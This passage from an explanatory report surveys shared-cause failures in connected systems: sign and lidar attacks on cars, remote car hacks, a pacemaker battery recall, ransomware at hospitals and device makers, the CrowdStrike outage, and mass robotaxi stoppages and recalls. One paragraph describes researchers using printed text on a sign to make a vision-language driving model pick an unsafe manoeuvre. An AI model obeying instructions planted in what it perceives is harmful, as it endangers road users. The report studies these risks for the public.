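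But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the one car that was fooled had it. The tests may also make cars look safer than they are, because a car moving at 5 mph has much longer to recognise a sign than one at normal speed. The team did not try fake signs on the four cars, although their analysis suggests that these would work better. Their estimate that the results cover at least a third of sign-reading cars sold in the US in 2023 is generous, since it counts all the cars sold by five brands.

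Many robotaxis also use lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Researchers have made some lidars detect objects that weren't there or miss real ones by sending them false pulses. The attacker has to aim at a sensor that may be moving fast, and some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses so that false ones are easier to reject. A robotaxi can also check its lidar against its cameras and radar, although this helps only if its software handles any disagreement safely.

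Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which works with both images and text. In 2025 a team led by researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz showed that instructions printed on a sign could make such a model choose an unsafe manoeuvre. They also misled a small robotic car this way. A conventional sign-recognition system wouldn't follow a written instruction, because it only sorts signs into types it already knows. The danger to the public depends on whether carmakers let vision-language models choose a car's manoeuvres, and on what other software checks those choices. The sticker attacks carried over badly to commercial cars, and printed instructions may or may not work better.

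### One junction or a whole fleet

An altered sign can only affect cars that pass it. If 10,000 cars a day pass a junction and 2% are of a model that the sign fools, about 200 cars a day will misread it. Most will have a driver who can still read the sign correctly. An attacker could print the same design for many junctions, but somebody has to put up each copy, and anyone who notices one can take it down. Robotaxis have no driver to correct the mistake, and every car in a fleet may make it. But an operator watching its fleet closely could spot the pattern and reroute its cars.

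An attack on a carmaker's servers could reach cars in many cities without anyone going near them. Over-the-air updates are the most worrying target, because on many cars they can change the software that controls driving. With a malicious update, an attacker might not need to find a way from the radio to the brakes. None of the attacks on the Jeep, Kias or Subarus used a maker's update servers. Of the three, only the Jeep attack could both reach hundreds of thousands of vehicles and control how they drove, and the researchers took control only of vehicles they had permission to hack.

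Nobody has publicly traced a death to a remote attack on a car. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns* reported that, after the Jeep demonstration, the company said none of its vehicles had ever been unlawfully hacked remotely in the real world. The company also knew of no injuries or accidents from the flaw, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles due to hacking vulnerability*. Fiat Chrysler was facing a recall and had reasons to say this, and a crash investigator who isn't looking for a hack could miss one. But a large attack would be hard to overlook, so it is reasonable to conclude that none has happened. As with other common-cause failures, the absence of a large attack so far is only weak evidence that none will happen.

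### Separated networks, signed updates and UN Regulation 155

The usual defence against the critical step is to separate the networks. A computer called a gateway sits between the parts that connect to the outside world and the parts that control driving, and passes on only permitted messages. The separation is only as secure as the gateway. In the Jeep, the second chip in the radio was a barrier of sorts until Valasek and Miller replaced its software.

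Signed updates make that kind of replacement much harder. The maker adds a digital signature to its software, and the car won't install anything without a valid one. In 2016 researchers at the Chinese company Tencent remotely took control of a Tesla's brakes. Tesla sent its cars a fix over the air within about ten days and added a signature check, whereas Jeep owners had waited for a USB drive. But a signature shows only that software was signed with the maker's key, so it can't stop an attacker who has stolen that key or slipped harmful code in before signing. A faulty update that the maker sends by mistake will also have a valid signature. Sending an update to a small group of cars first helps in those cases.

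Neither defence would have stopped the attacks on Kia and Subaru, because the commands came through the makers' own systems and the cars were built to accept them. Better website security would have helped, and so would a second check before anyone could add a new user to a car. The strongest safeguard was that those systems offered no command for braking or steering. Biotronik says its implants have a similar limit.

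UN Regulation 155 is the main international rule on car cybersecurity. To get a new type of vehicle approved, a manufacturer must have an audited process for managing cyber risks throughout the vehicle's life. It must also show that it has assessed and dealt with the risks to that type, and keep monitoring for attacks after the vehicles go on sale. In the EU, the regulation has applied to new types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A companion rule, Regulation 156, covers software updates. The United States has no equivalent approval system.

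It is hard to tell how much the regulation has helped, because serious attacks on cars were already so rare that a fall in their number would hardly show. The Subaru flaw reached cars in Japan, where Regulation 155 had applied to some new models since 2022. The exposed cars may not have been approved under it, but an audit of a maker's process can miss a badly built employee website. The regulation has at least changed what makers sell. In 2024 Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU because updating its older electronics to comply would have cost too much. Petrol Macans already on European roads do not have to comply.

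## What has gone wrong with heart devices and hospital care in practice

The attacks on implants and cars described so far were experiments, and the published accounts of them include no confirmed case of a hacked implant injuring a patient. The documented harm to heart patients and people in hospital has come from faulty devices and from computer failures that disrupted care.

### A battery fault in a family of pacemakers

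Some of Boston Scientific's ACCOLADE pacemakers have batteries that develop high internal resistance, which the FDA attributes to a manufacturing problem. These batteries can power normal pacing, but their voltage drops when the pacemaker needs extra power, for example to communicate by radio. If the voltage drops too far, the pacemaker's computer restarts. Three restarts within 48 hours put the device into a backup state called Safety Mode, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers*.

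Safety Mode is meant to keep a patient alive when the main system fails. It paces at a fixed rate, and clinicians can't adjust it. It is also more likely to mistake electrical signals from the chest muscles for heartbeats, which can cause it to withhold pulses the patient needs. Once an ACCOLADE pacemaker has entered Safety Mode permanently, a surgeon has to replace it.

Most of the affected pacemakers entered Safety Mode during check-ups, while clinicians were reading the devices' data. But the first two patients reported to have died depended on pacing, and their pacemakers had entered Safety Mode outside a clinic, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA and Boston Scientific issue urgent alert about pacemaker failures*.

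The first recall, in December 2024, covered about 203,000 pacemakers worldwide, all built before September 2018, a company spokesperson told MedTech Dive. Later recalls covered more than a million. By 18 March 2026 Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem, according to the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*.

If the total was one million pacemakers, there was about one reported serious injury for every 400 devices and one death for every 250,000. These figures are rough because some of the deaths may have had other causes and doctors may not have reported every case. Under US reporting rules, an injury also counts as serious if the patient needs surgery to prevent permanent damage, so many of the 2,557 reported injuries may be cases where a patient needed a new pacemaker early.

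Boston Scientific's first software fix caused new problems. The update, released in August 2025, tested the battery and turned off the pacemaker's longer-range radio if the resistance was too high. But it didn't block every kind of radio activity. A magnet near the pacemaker could also make it misread the test, and some patients lost the radio link unnecessarily. A second update, in March 2026, corrected both errors.

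Even the second update left some risk. According to the FDA, a check-up could still trigger Safety Mode for some patients who depended on pacing, had no home monitoring and used certain models with three years or less of battery life left. The battery warning could also be too sensitive, which might lead surgeons to replace pacemakers too early. Boston Scientific was working on another update to improve the test.

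The battery fault was in the hardware, while the errors in the first update were a small example of the malfunction route. No attacker or AI caused either problem. The update's errors could reach many patients because the devices shared a design, but they affected only radio links and battery tests. A similar mistake in the software that controls pacing could have been much worse.

The number of serious injuries is about 50 times the casualty threshold in California's SB 53, but the injuries happened one by one over months or years, not in a single incident, because the batteries deteriorated at different times. That gave the company time to notice the pattern and warn doctors. It might not have had that time if a bad update had stopped every pacemaker on the same day.

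### How a hacked implant could go unnoticed

As with cars, the absence of confirmed injuries is fairly good evidence against a large attack on implants. It is much weaker evidence against an attack on a single implant, because somebody has to suspect an attack before they can report it to the FDA.

Many people with heart implants have serious heart disease, so a sudden death may not seem suspicious. Doctors don't check every implant after a patient dies, and when they do, an attack that drained the battery could look like an ordinary battery fault. If the attacker had replayed genuine commands, the implant's records might not show that they didn't come from a clinic.

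An attack on many patients would be harder to hide. Only two deaths had been reported when Boston Scientific and the FDA issued their urgent alert about ACCOLADE pacemakers. Those cases were easier to spot because the pacemakers were still in Safety Mode, which an attacker might be able to avoid. But if dozens of people with the same model died within a few weeks, the manufacturer and regulators would have a strong reason to examine the devices.

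### Attacks on three manufacturers in 2026

In 2026 attackers broke into three large medical device makers. The attacks are known to have affected the companies' computers, data and deliveries. None of the companies reported that an attacker had taken control of a patient's device.

The first was Stryker, which makes surgical equipment, artificial joints and the LIFEPAK defibrillators that ambulance crews use. The attack on 11 March wiped almost 80,000 Windows devices, HIPAA Journal (2026) reported, and Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran, claimed responsibility. Security experts thought the attackers had probably misused Microsoft Intune, a tool for managing a company's computers remotely, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Cyberattack on Stryker Highlights Geopolitical Tensions and Security Risks*. Companies use Intune to erase lost or stolen laptops, so an attacker who controls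 it may not need special software to do a lot of damage.

The attack also delayed some operations because Stryker temporarily couldn't deliver some items prepared for individual patients, according to Reuters' *Stryker cyberattack delays surgeries for some patients, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) told hospitals that LIFEPAK devices worked independently of its network and were unaffected. The company also said that Mako, its system for hip, knee and shoulder surgery, was not a connected device. CNN reported that the attack had apparently disrupted Lifenet, which emergency crews use to send patient data to hospitals, but a Stryker representative told Healthcare Innovation that systems used by customers were unaffected. By 3 April, Stryker said it was fully operational again.

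Medtronic also had a breach in April, as Muncaster (2026) notes in *Boston Scientific Suffers Global Disruption After Cyber Incident*. The breach involved patient data, and Medtronic said its devices were unaffected.

Boston Scientific discovered a cyberattack on 25 August, five months after its second ACCOLADE update. The company lost access to systems it needed to manufacture products and to process and ship orders. Boston Scientific's *Update on recent cybersecurity incident* (2026) says that the intruders reached only some on-premises systems and that its cloud systems were unaffected. The company knew of no effect on how implants worked. Clinics could still read implants with a programmer, and patients who already had home monitoring could keep using it.

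Boston Scientific couldn't, however, activate home monitors for patients with new implants, so their clinics received no data from home. New insertable cardiac monitors, which record the heart's rhythm but don't treat it, could still record, but patients had to visit a clinic to have the recordings read. The company restored activation on 8 September, two weeks after it discovered the attack, according to its *Cardiac Device Remote Monitoring Activation Capability Restored* (2026).

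Two weeks without home monitoring is a small risk for most patients, but it can matter for some, such as those with recalled ACCOLADE pacemakers, because the FDA's notice bases their follow-up partly on whether they have home monitoring.

The business recovered more slowly. By 8 September Boston Scientific's main distribution centres were shipping at or above normal levels, but the company no longer expected to meet its 2026 financial forecast, according to Insurance Journal's *Boston Scientific Says Unlikely to Meet 2026 Forecast After Cyberattack Disruption* (2026). A spokesperson wouldn't tell The Record (2026) whether the attack involved ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's computers until they pay.

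Most of the reassurance about devices comes from the manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in giving it. Boston Scientific was still investigating when it published its updates. But its account is plausible, because a pacemaker doesn't need the maker's network to pace a heart. Hospitals depend much more directly on their computers, and there is better evidence that cyberattacks on hospitals have led to deaths.

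### Deaths during ransomware attacks on hospitals

The best evidence comes from *Hacked to Pieces?*, a study of US hospitals by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay. It identified 74 ransomware attacks between 2016 and 2021, which affected 163 hospitals, and then examined claims for patients in traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

In the first week of an attack, the number of patients treated fell by 17–25%, depending on the type of care. The hospitals treated 26% fewer emergency patients who arrived by ambulance, and their revenue from outpatient scans and other imaging fell by 44%. Patient numbers returned to normal within two to three weeks.

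To estimate the effect on deaths, the researchers looked at patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack. They calculated how much more often these patients died than patients discharged in the previous five weeks, then subtracted the same gap at hospitals without an attack. They subtracted this second gap because people with long stays are more likely to be in hospital on any given day and tend to be sicker, so some gap would be expected even without an attack.

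One comparison group was hospitals in the same state but outside the local area, since nearby hospitals might be treating patients diverted from the attacked one. The other was hospitals attacked later.

| Attacks and comparison group | Extra deaths per 1,000 patients already in hospital | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks, compared with other hospitals in the state | 7.7 | 20.7% |
| All attacks, compared with hospitals attacked later | 12 | 36.0% |
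| The 31 most severe attacks, range across both groups | 12.8–18.7 | 35.9–55.3% |

These figures come from an earlier working paper. The journal version, *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), found a 34–38% increase in deaths in hospital, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). That is close to the working paper's estimate from hospitals attacked later.

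The first estimate in the table is statistically weak. If attacks had no effect on deaths, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want this probability to be below 5%. The larger effect in severe attacks makes a real effect more likely, because we would expect this pattern if disruption was killing patients. But McGlave and colleagues identified severe attacks from news reports of diverted ambulances or delayed care, and journalists may have paid more attention to attacks in which patients suffered.

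More seriously, the working paper found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some of the patients who died may already have been close to death and lost only days or weeks of life to the attack. A real increase may also have been too small to stand out among all the other deaths in that period. The study therefore supports the claim that attacks cause deaths in hospital, but we can't tell from it how many years of life patients lost.

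The harm was also uneven, with an estimated increase of about 22 deaths per 1,000 among Black patients already in hospital. The researchers found no increase in deaths at nearby hospitals, which took in most of the patients that attacked hospitals could not treat.

The working paper's estimates for all attacks imply about one extra death in a hospital with 100 such Medicare patients. The largest attack in the study affected 22 hospitals. If each had 100 of these patients, we would expect about 17 to 26 extra deaths. Reaching 50 deaths would take 42 to 65 hospitals with that many of these patients, not counting deaths among patients with other insurance. All the attacks took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so the criminals didn't need a modern AI chatbot to cause this harm.

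### A delayed blood test in London

Researchers can't tell from statistics which patients died because of an attack, but an investigation in London linked one death to a specific delay. On 3 June 2024 a ransomware attack hit Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The two worst-affected hospital trusts cancelled more than 10,000 appointments, and many family doctors couldn't order blood tests.

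King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust reviewed the care of a patient who died unexpectedly during the attack. It found that several factors contributed to the death, including a long wait, caused by the attack, for a blood test result, according to BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025). The trust didn't say that the patient would have lived if the result had arrived on time.

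The BBC reported that the Health Service Journal had counted nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack. Patient care suffered in 170 of them, with one case of severe harm, 14 of moderate harm and the rest of low harm. Qilin, the criminal group responsible, said it was sorry for the harm but denied that it was to blame.

The hospitals and surgeries all relied on the same laboratory company, so the attackers didn't have to break into each one. This is another common-cause failure, and we could easily miss it if we looked only at the hospitals' security. The death became public only about a year later, after investigators had reviewed the patient's care in detail. Without that review, it might have seemed unrelated to the attack.

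### The CrowdStrike outage

A software fault can disrupt many hospitals at once, even when no one is attacking them. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. The update went out over the internet, so it could reach hospitals in many cities on the same day. Abbott's 2017 pacemaker update, by contrast, required each patient to visit a clinic.

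A study in JAMA Network Open tried to measure the CrowdStrike outage's effect on US hospitals from the outside, by regularly checking whether their internet addresses and systems for sharing medical records were responding. It detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025).

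Of the 1,098 services that stopped responding, 239 were directly relevant to patients. These included systems for viewing scans and patient records, as well as websites for booking appointments. Many services recovered within six hours, but 43 were down for more than two days.

CrowdStrike called the study "junk science", objecting that the researchers hadn't asked the hospitals whether they used Windows or CrowdStrike's software, or whether the services had been down. This is a reasonable objection to the exact count, and the researchers acknowledged that a failure to respond could have other causes. But it casts little doubt on the broader finding, because many health systems confirmed at the time that the outage had interrupted their computers. The study may also have missed some disruption, since services in the cloud or behind firewalls were harder to check.

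The study counted unavailable services, so it doesn't show whether any patients died. Applying the death rates from the ransomware study to all 759 hospitals would probably exaggerate the harm. Ransomware can disrupt a hospital for weeks, while many of these services were back the same day. A broken booking website is also much less dangerous than a missing scan.

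## What has gone wrong with self-driving fleets in practice

Robotaxis have caused trouble while their software was running, whereas most of the harm in hospitals came from computers that stopped working. A robotaxi's software controls when it goes, stops and asks for help. The whole fleet shares that software, so hundreds of cars can mishandle the same kind of situation on the same evening.

### What a robotaxi does when it is unsure

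When a robotaxi's software can't determine whether it is safe to continue, the car can pull over, stop where it is, or send a question to remote staff and wait. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a team of "fleet response" agents who answer such questions, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The car's software still does the driving, unlike in the remote takeovers that car hackers have demonstrated.

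A self-driving car that can't finish its trip should reach a "minimal risk condition", a term from J3016, a standard that sorts automated driving into levels. At level 4, a car must be able to reach safety without a human taking over. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has been pushing for four years to add a minimum requirement to the standard. He argues that a car that simply pauses in a busy lane, where a human driver wouldn't, may not deserve to be called level 4.

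Stopping is usually sensible for a single self-driving car. A stationary car won't run anyone over, other drivers can often go around it, and if it blocks a street, an ambulance can take the next one. But if a hundred cars stop in the same district, the next street may be blocked too, tow trucks may not get through, and remote staff have to help a hundred cars at once.

A self-driving car can also cause harm by trying to pull over after a crash. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. Regulators took away Cruise's permit, and the company eventually shut down its robotaxi service.

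### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day.

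Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state. The first lights failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At around 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers took longer. Some cars waited at junctions for answers, which made traffic worse. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and restarted most of the service the next day.

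Waymo had about 70 people on duty at any given time to help its fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars, or roughly 36 for each person. That may be plenty on a normal day, but if 800 cars requested help at the same time and each request took a minute to answer, the last car would wait more than 11 minutes, even if no car in any other city needed help.

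A waiting car also holds up the traffic behind it. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in images from that evening were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have had to release particular cars first. He suggests that a poor system for sorting requests could make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were at some point in the area without power. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company had to report as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to collect it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars.

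The number of stops is a poor measure of the harm. Waymo says the count includes some stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and the company didn't publish how long each stop lasted or where it happened.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate reports of incidents with self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters had to move another at the burning substation so that more crews could get in. A third blocked a street while a fire crew was trying to reach a different fire. Robotaxis also held up public transport, in one case for 41 minutes.

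SFMTA doesn't attribute any death or injury to these delays. It says that its records are incomplete, because staff put their normal duties ahead of paperwork in an emergency, and that the effects of the robotaxis are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

Dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. They called Waymo's emergency-services hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Reports from the public and city staff peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Refusing new passengers stops the problem from growing but doesn't clear the cars already stuck.

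CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed, but Waymo blamed the backlog of confirmation requests in its filing. The filing is probably more reliable, because it gives a detailed sequence of events and because nearly all the stopped cars later drove on. Waymo has an interest in how the event looks, but its explanation is unflattering, since the company had designed the requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller and hadn't adapted them to the larger one.

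Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests from its cars about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so cars there need to ask less often. These changes should help in another power cut but may do little in an emergency with a different cause.

On 4 July 2026, several self-driving cars stalled in traffic lanes in San Francisco, where more than 100,000 people had come to the waterfront for fireworks. Some cars reportedly ran out of battery, and tow trucks took three to four hours to remove some of the stalled cars, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations after recent Waymo disruptions*. The city had planned for the crowds and set up a geofence, a digital boundary meant to manage traffic.

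California had adopted new rules in April, between the two events. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare an emergency zone, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. Some of the rules were due to take effect only over the following months.

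The 30-second rule directly addresses the hours dispatchers spent on hold. The order to leave a zone is less certain to work, because a car that is waiting for an answer or stuck behind another robotaxi may be unable to move. After the fireworks, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to also require companies to keep disabled cars from blocking traffic lanes.

### The Wuhan stoppage

Late on 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, which belongs to the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, in central China. A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police said that all the passengers got out safely and no one was injured. The doors could open, but some passengers were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some spent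 nearly two hours in the cars.

The police blamed a "system failure" and said that the investigation was continuing. A hundred days later, the Chinese column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026) said that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped on the spot under a safety policy. The column names no source for this, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

The same column reports several collisions in which other vehicles rear-ended stopped robotaxis. These reports can be consistent with the police statement, since a collision doesn't always injure anyone. The column also says that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours and got no effective help from the emergency button or the phone in the car before traffic police arrived.

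If the column is right about the cause, the Wuhan cars failed differently from those in San Francisco. Waymo's staff had more questions than they could answer, while Apollo Go's cars would all have lost the connection at once and followed the same instruction to stop. Stopping on the spot might be reasonable for a car that loses its signal on a quiet street, but on an elevated road it leaves passengers surrounded by fast traffic with nowhere safe to walk.

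China responded much more strongly than California did to the power cut. Regulators stopped issuing new licences for self-driving vehicles, told local governments to review their own safety and suspended Apollo Go's service in Wuhan, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. While new licences were suspended, companies couldn't add robotaxis or expand to new cities, but Apollo Go's rivals said their existing services were running normally. In July most of the Wuhan cars were still parked under covers, according to the Chinese column.

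A draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, would address the suspected cause by requiring the car's onboard system to handle the situation sensibly when the connection is unstable or remote help fails. Such a system is harder to build than a faster hotline, but it would help with failures like San Francisco's as well as Wuhan's.

Both stoppages were malfunctions, and neither came near any of the thresholds for a catastrophe. But they show that common-cause failures happen in robotaxi fleets, and that the cause can be outside the cars' software, as when a power cut stopped cars in San Francisco.

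### Waymo's recalls

The cars in a fleet can also all make the same wrong decision and keep driving when they should stop. Waymo recalled its cars several times in 2025 and 2026 for errors of this kind, most of which it can correct with an over-the-air update.

The May 2026 recall came after an empty Waymo drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio during extreme weather on 20 April, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) reports that the car slowed but still entered the water, on a road with a 40 mph limit.

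Waymo issued the June recall after some of its cars entered freeway construction zones. The recall notice quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* lists six cases in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp-closure signs, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), said it believed that every recalled car had the defect.

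According to the notice, part of the problem was that the cars could give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. This is harder to correct than a camera that misses a cone, because engineers have to make the car less willing to enter a construction zone without making it brake suddenly in front of a lorry, including in situations they haven't thought of.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, described in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a summary of the filings on the car website AutoSpies. One recall was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept going.

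The other was about police officers directing traffic by hand. On 8 May a Waymo stopped when an officer told it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car drove forward into a collision. The Waymo apparently didn't keep the officer's signal in memory, as most of the commercial cars in the road-sign tests described earlier did with signs that disappeared from view.

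| Recall | Cars | Error | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Passing stopped school buses | At least 19 in Austin |
| May 2026 | About 3,800 | Entering flooded roads | The San Antonio incident, which led Waymo to review similar situations |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | At least 13 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Continuing in closed freeway lanes | 11 between 1 October and 9 November |
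| November 2026 | 4,488 | Driving on after losing sight of an officer | One collision, on 8 May |

Waymo reported no injuries from its cars' mistakes in the San Antonio flood or the closed freeway lanes. The mistakes were still dangerous, especially for road workers, who rely on drivers to stay out of coned-off lanes.

### School buses and the freeway ban

A single update can correct every car in a robotaxi fleet, whereas millions of human drivers have to learn from their own mistakes. This advantage depends on the correction working, and two of Waymo's corrections did not fully work.

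American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. The Austin school district listed 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses, including one while a student was still in the road. At least five came after the company said it had fixed the software, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A year later, in November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had failed in nearly 3,000 cars. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

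The construction-zone errors followed a similar course. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. It stopped in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled the cars in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

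On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, according to the DMV, the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can deal with construction zones and emergency vehicles.

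The ban applies only in California, but Waymo stopped offering freeway rides everywhere. It continued testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Its cars could still carry passengers on ordinary streets. The restriction was much narrower than the loss of Cruise's permit and suited an error the cars make on one kind of road.

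The three Waymos that drove into a closed area near Burlingame are a small example of the risk of shared software. If three human drivers had done this, we might suspect that one had followed another or that the signs were bad. With the Waymos, it is also possible that each car made the same mistake independently because they all run the same software, and that a fourth would have made it too.

### What the crash statistics measure

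Waymo's cars nevertheless seem to injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. In a peer-reviewed study published in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers analyzed 56.7 million miles that the cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

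For a fair comparison, the researchers used police crash reports and mileage estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They excluded freeways and adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also allowed for minor crashes that people never report to the police, because leaving these out would make human drivers look safer than they are. The researchers work for Waymo, but the difference is large enough that their choices are unlikely to explain all of it.

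Waymo's more recent claims are similar. According to Potter, the company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year, but the company had put many more cars on the road.

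The same caution applies to the state's crash count for 2026. Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 crashes with self-driving vehicles by 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). It is hard to judge safety from these figures without knowing how many miles each company drove and who caused each crash.

Baidu makes a similar claim for Apollo Go. Less than eight months after the Wuhan stoppage, Robin Li, who runs the company, said that its robotaxis were about ten times as safe as human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC* (2026). His claim could be true despite the stoppage, because cars that often stop safely when they don't need to may still have very few crashes.

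The study comparing Waymo with human drivers excluded freeways, where the construction-zone errors happened. It also covered too few miles to compare fatal crash rates reliably. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so at that rate we would expect about one or none in the study's 56.7 million miles. A difference of one or two could easily be luck.

More miles would fill both of those gaps, but they wouldn't tell us much about failures of a whole fleet. A per-mile rate counts each mile as a separate test of the cars. During the San Francisco power cut, 829 cars drove thousands of miles between them, but they all faced the same event. For estimating what happens in a blackout, those miles are closer to one observation than to thousands. Waymo could drive another 100 million miles in ordinary traffic without learning how its fleet would behave after an earthquake.

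Injury statistics also leave out most of the harm from a stoppage. If a patient dies because a stalled robotaxi delayed the ambulance, the death won't count as a crash. Crash statistics also wouldn't include a March 2026 incident in Austin, when a Waymo froze across a street during the response to a mass shooting and an ambulance had to reverse and take another route, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

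Waymo doesn't think the power cut raised any safety problem that the state's new robotaxi rules needed to address. It told the Public Utilities Commission that its cars had handled the great majority of dark traffic lights correctly and that it had already made improvements. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and that less human interference would make them safer.

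Two prominent critics are more worried about the size of the fleets. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the power cut "a shot across the bow" and said an earthquake would have been a real problem. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes him as saying, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants federal rules requiring backup remote staff for a catastrophic failure. Both say companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

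Koopman and Cummings have the stronger argument. Waymo's crash record is a good reason to let its cars carry passengers on an ordinary day, but it doesn't measure how many would stop in a blackout. That number can rise as a company adds cars, even if its crash rate falls. A limit tied to fleet size is therefore reasonable, although nobody has enough experience to say where it should be set.

San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans, test them with the city, including on real roads if the city asks, and update them as their fleets grow. It also wants to know how many cars stop, where and for how long. Waymo voluntarily disclosed its totals for the power cut, but it still claims confidentiality for its regular reports on stoppages. The city therefore can't see the detailed figures it would need to plan for the next mass stoppage, although journalists can check Waymo's crash rate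 in federal data.

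## GPS jamming, false signals and timing errors on record

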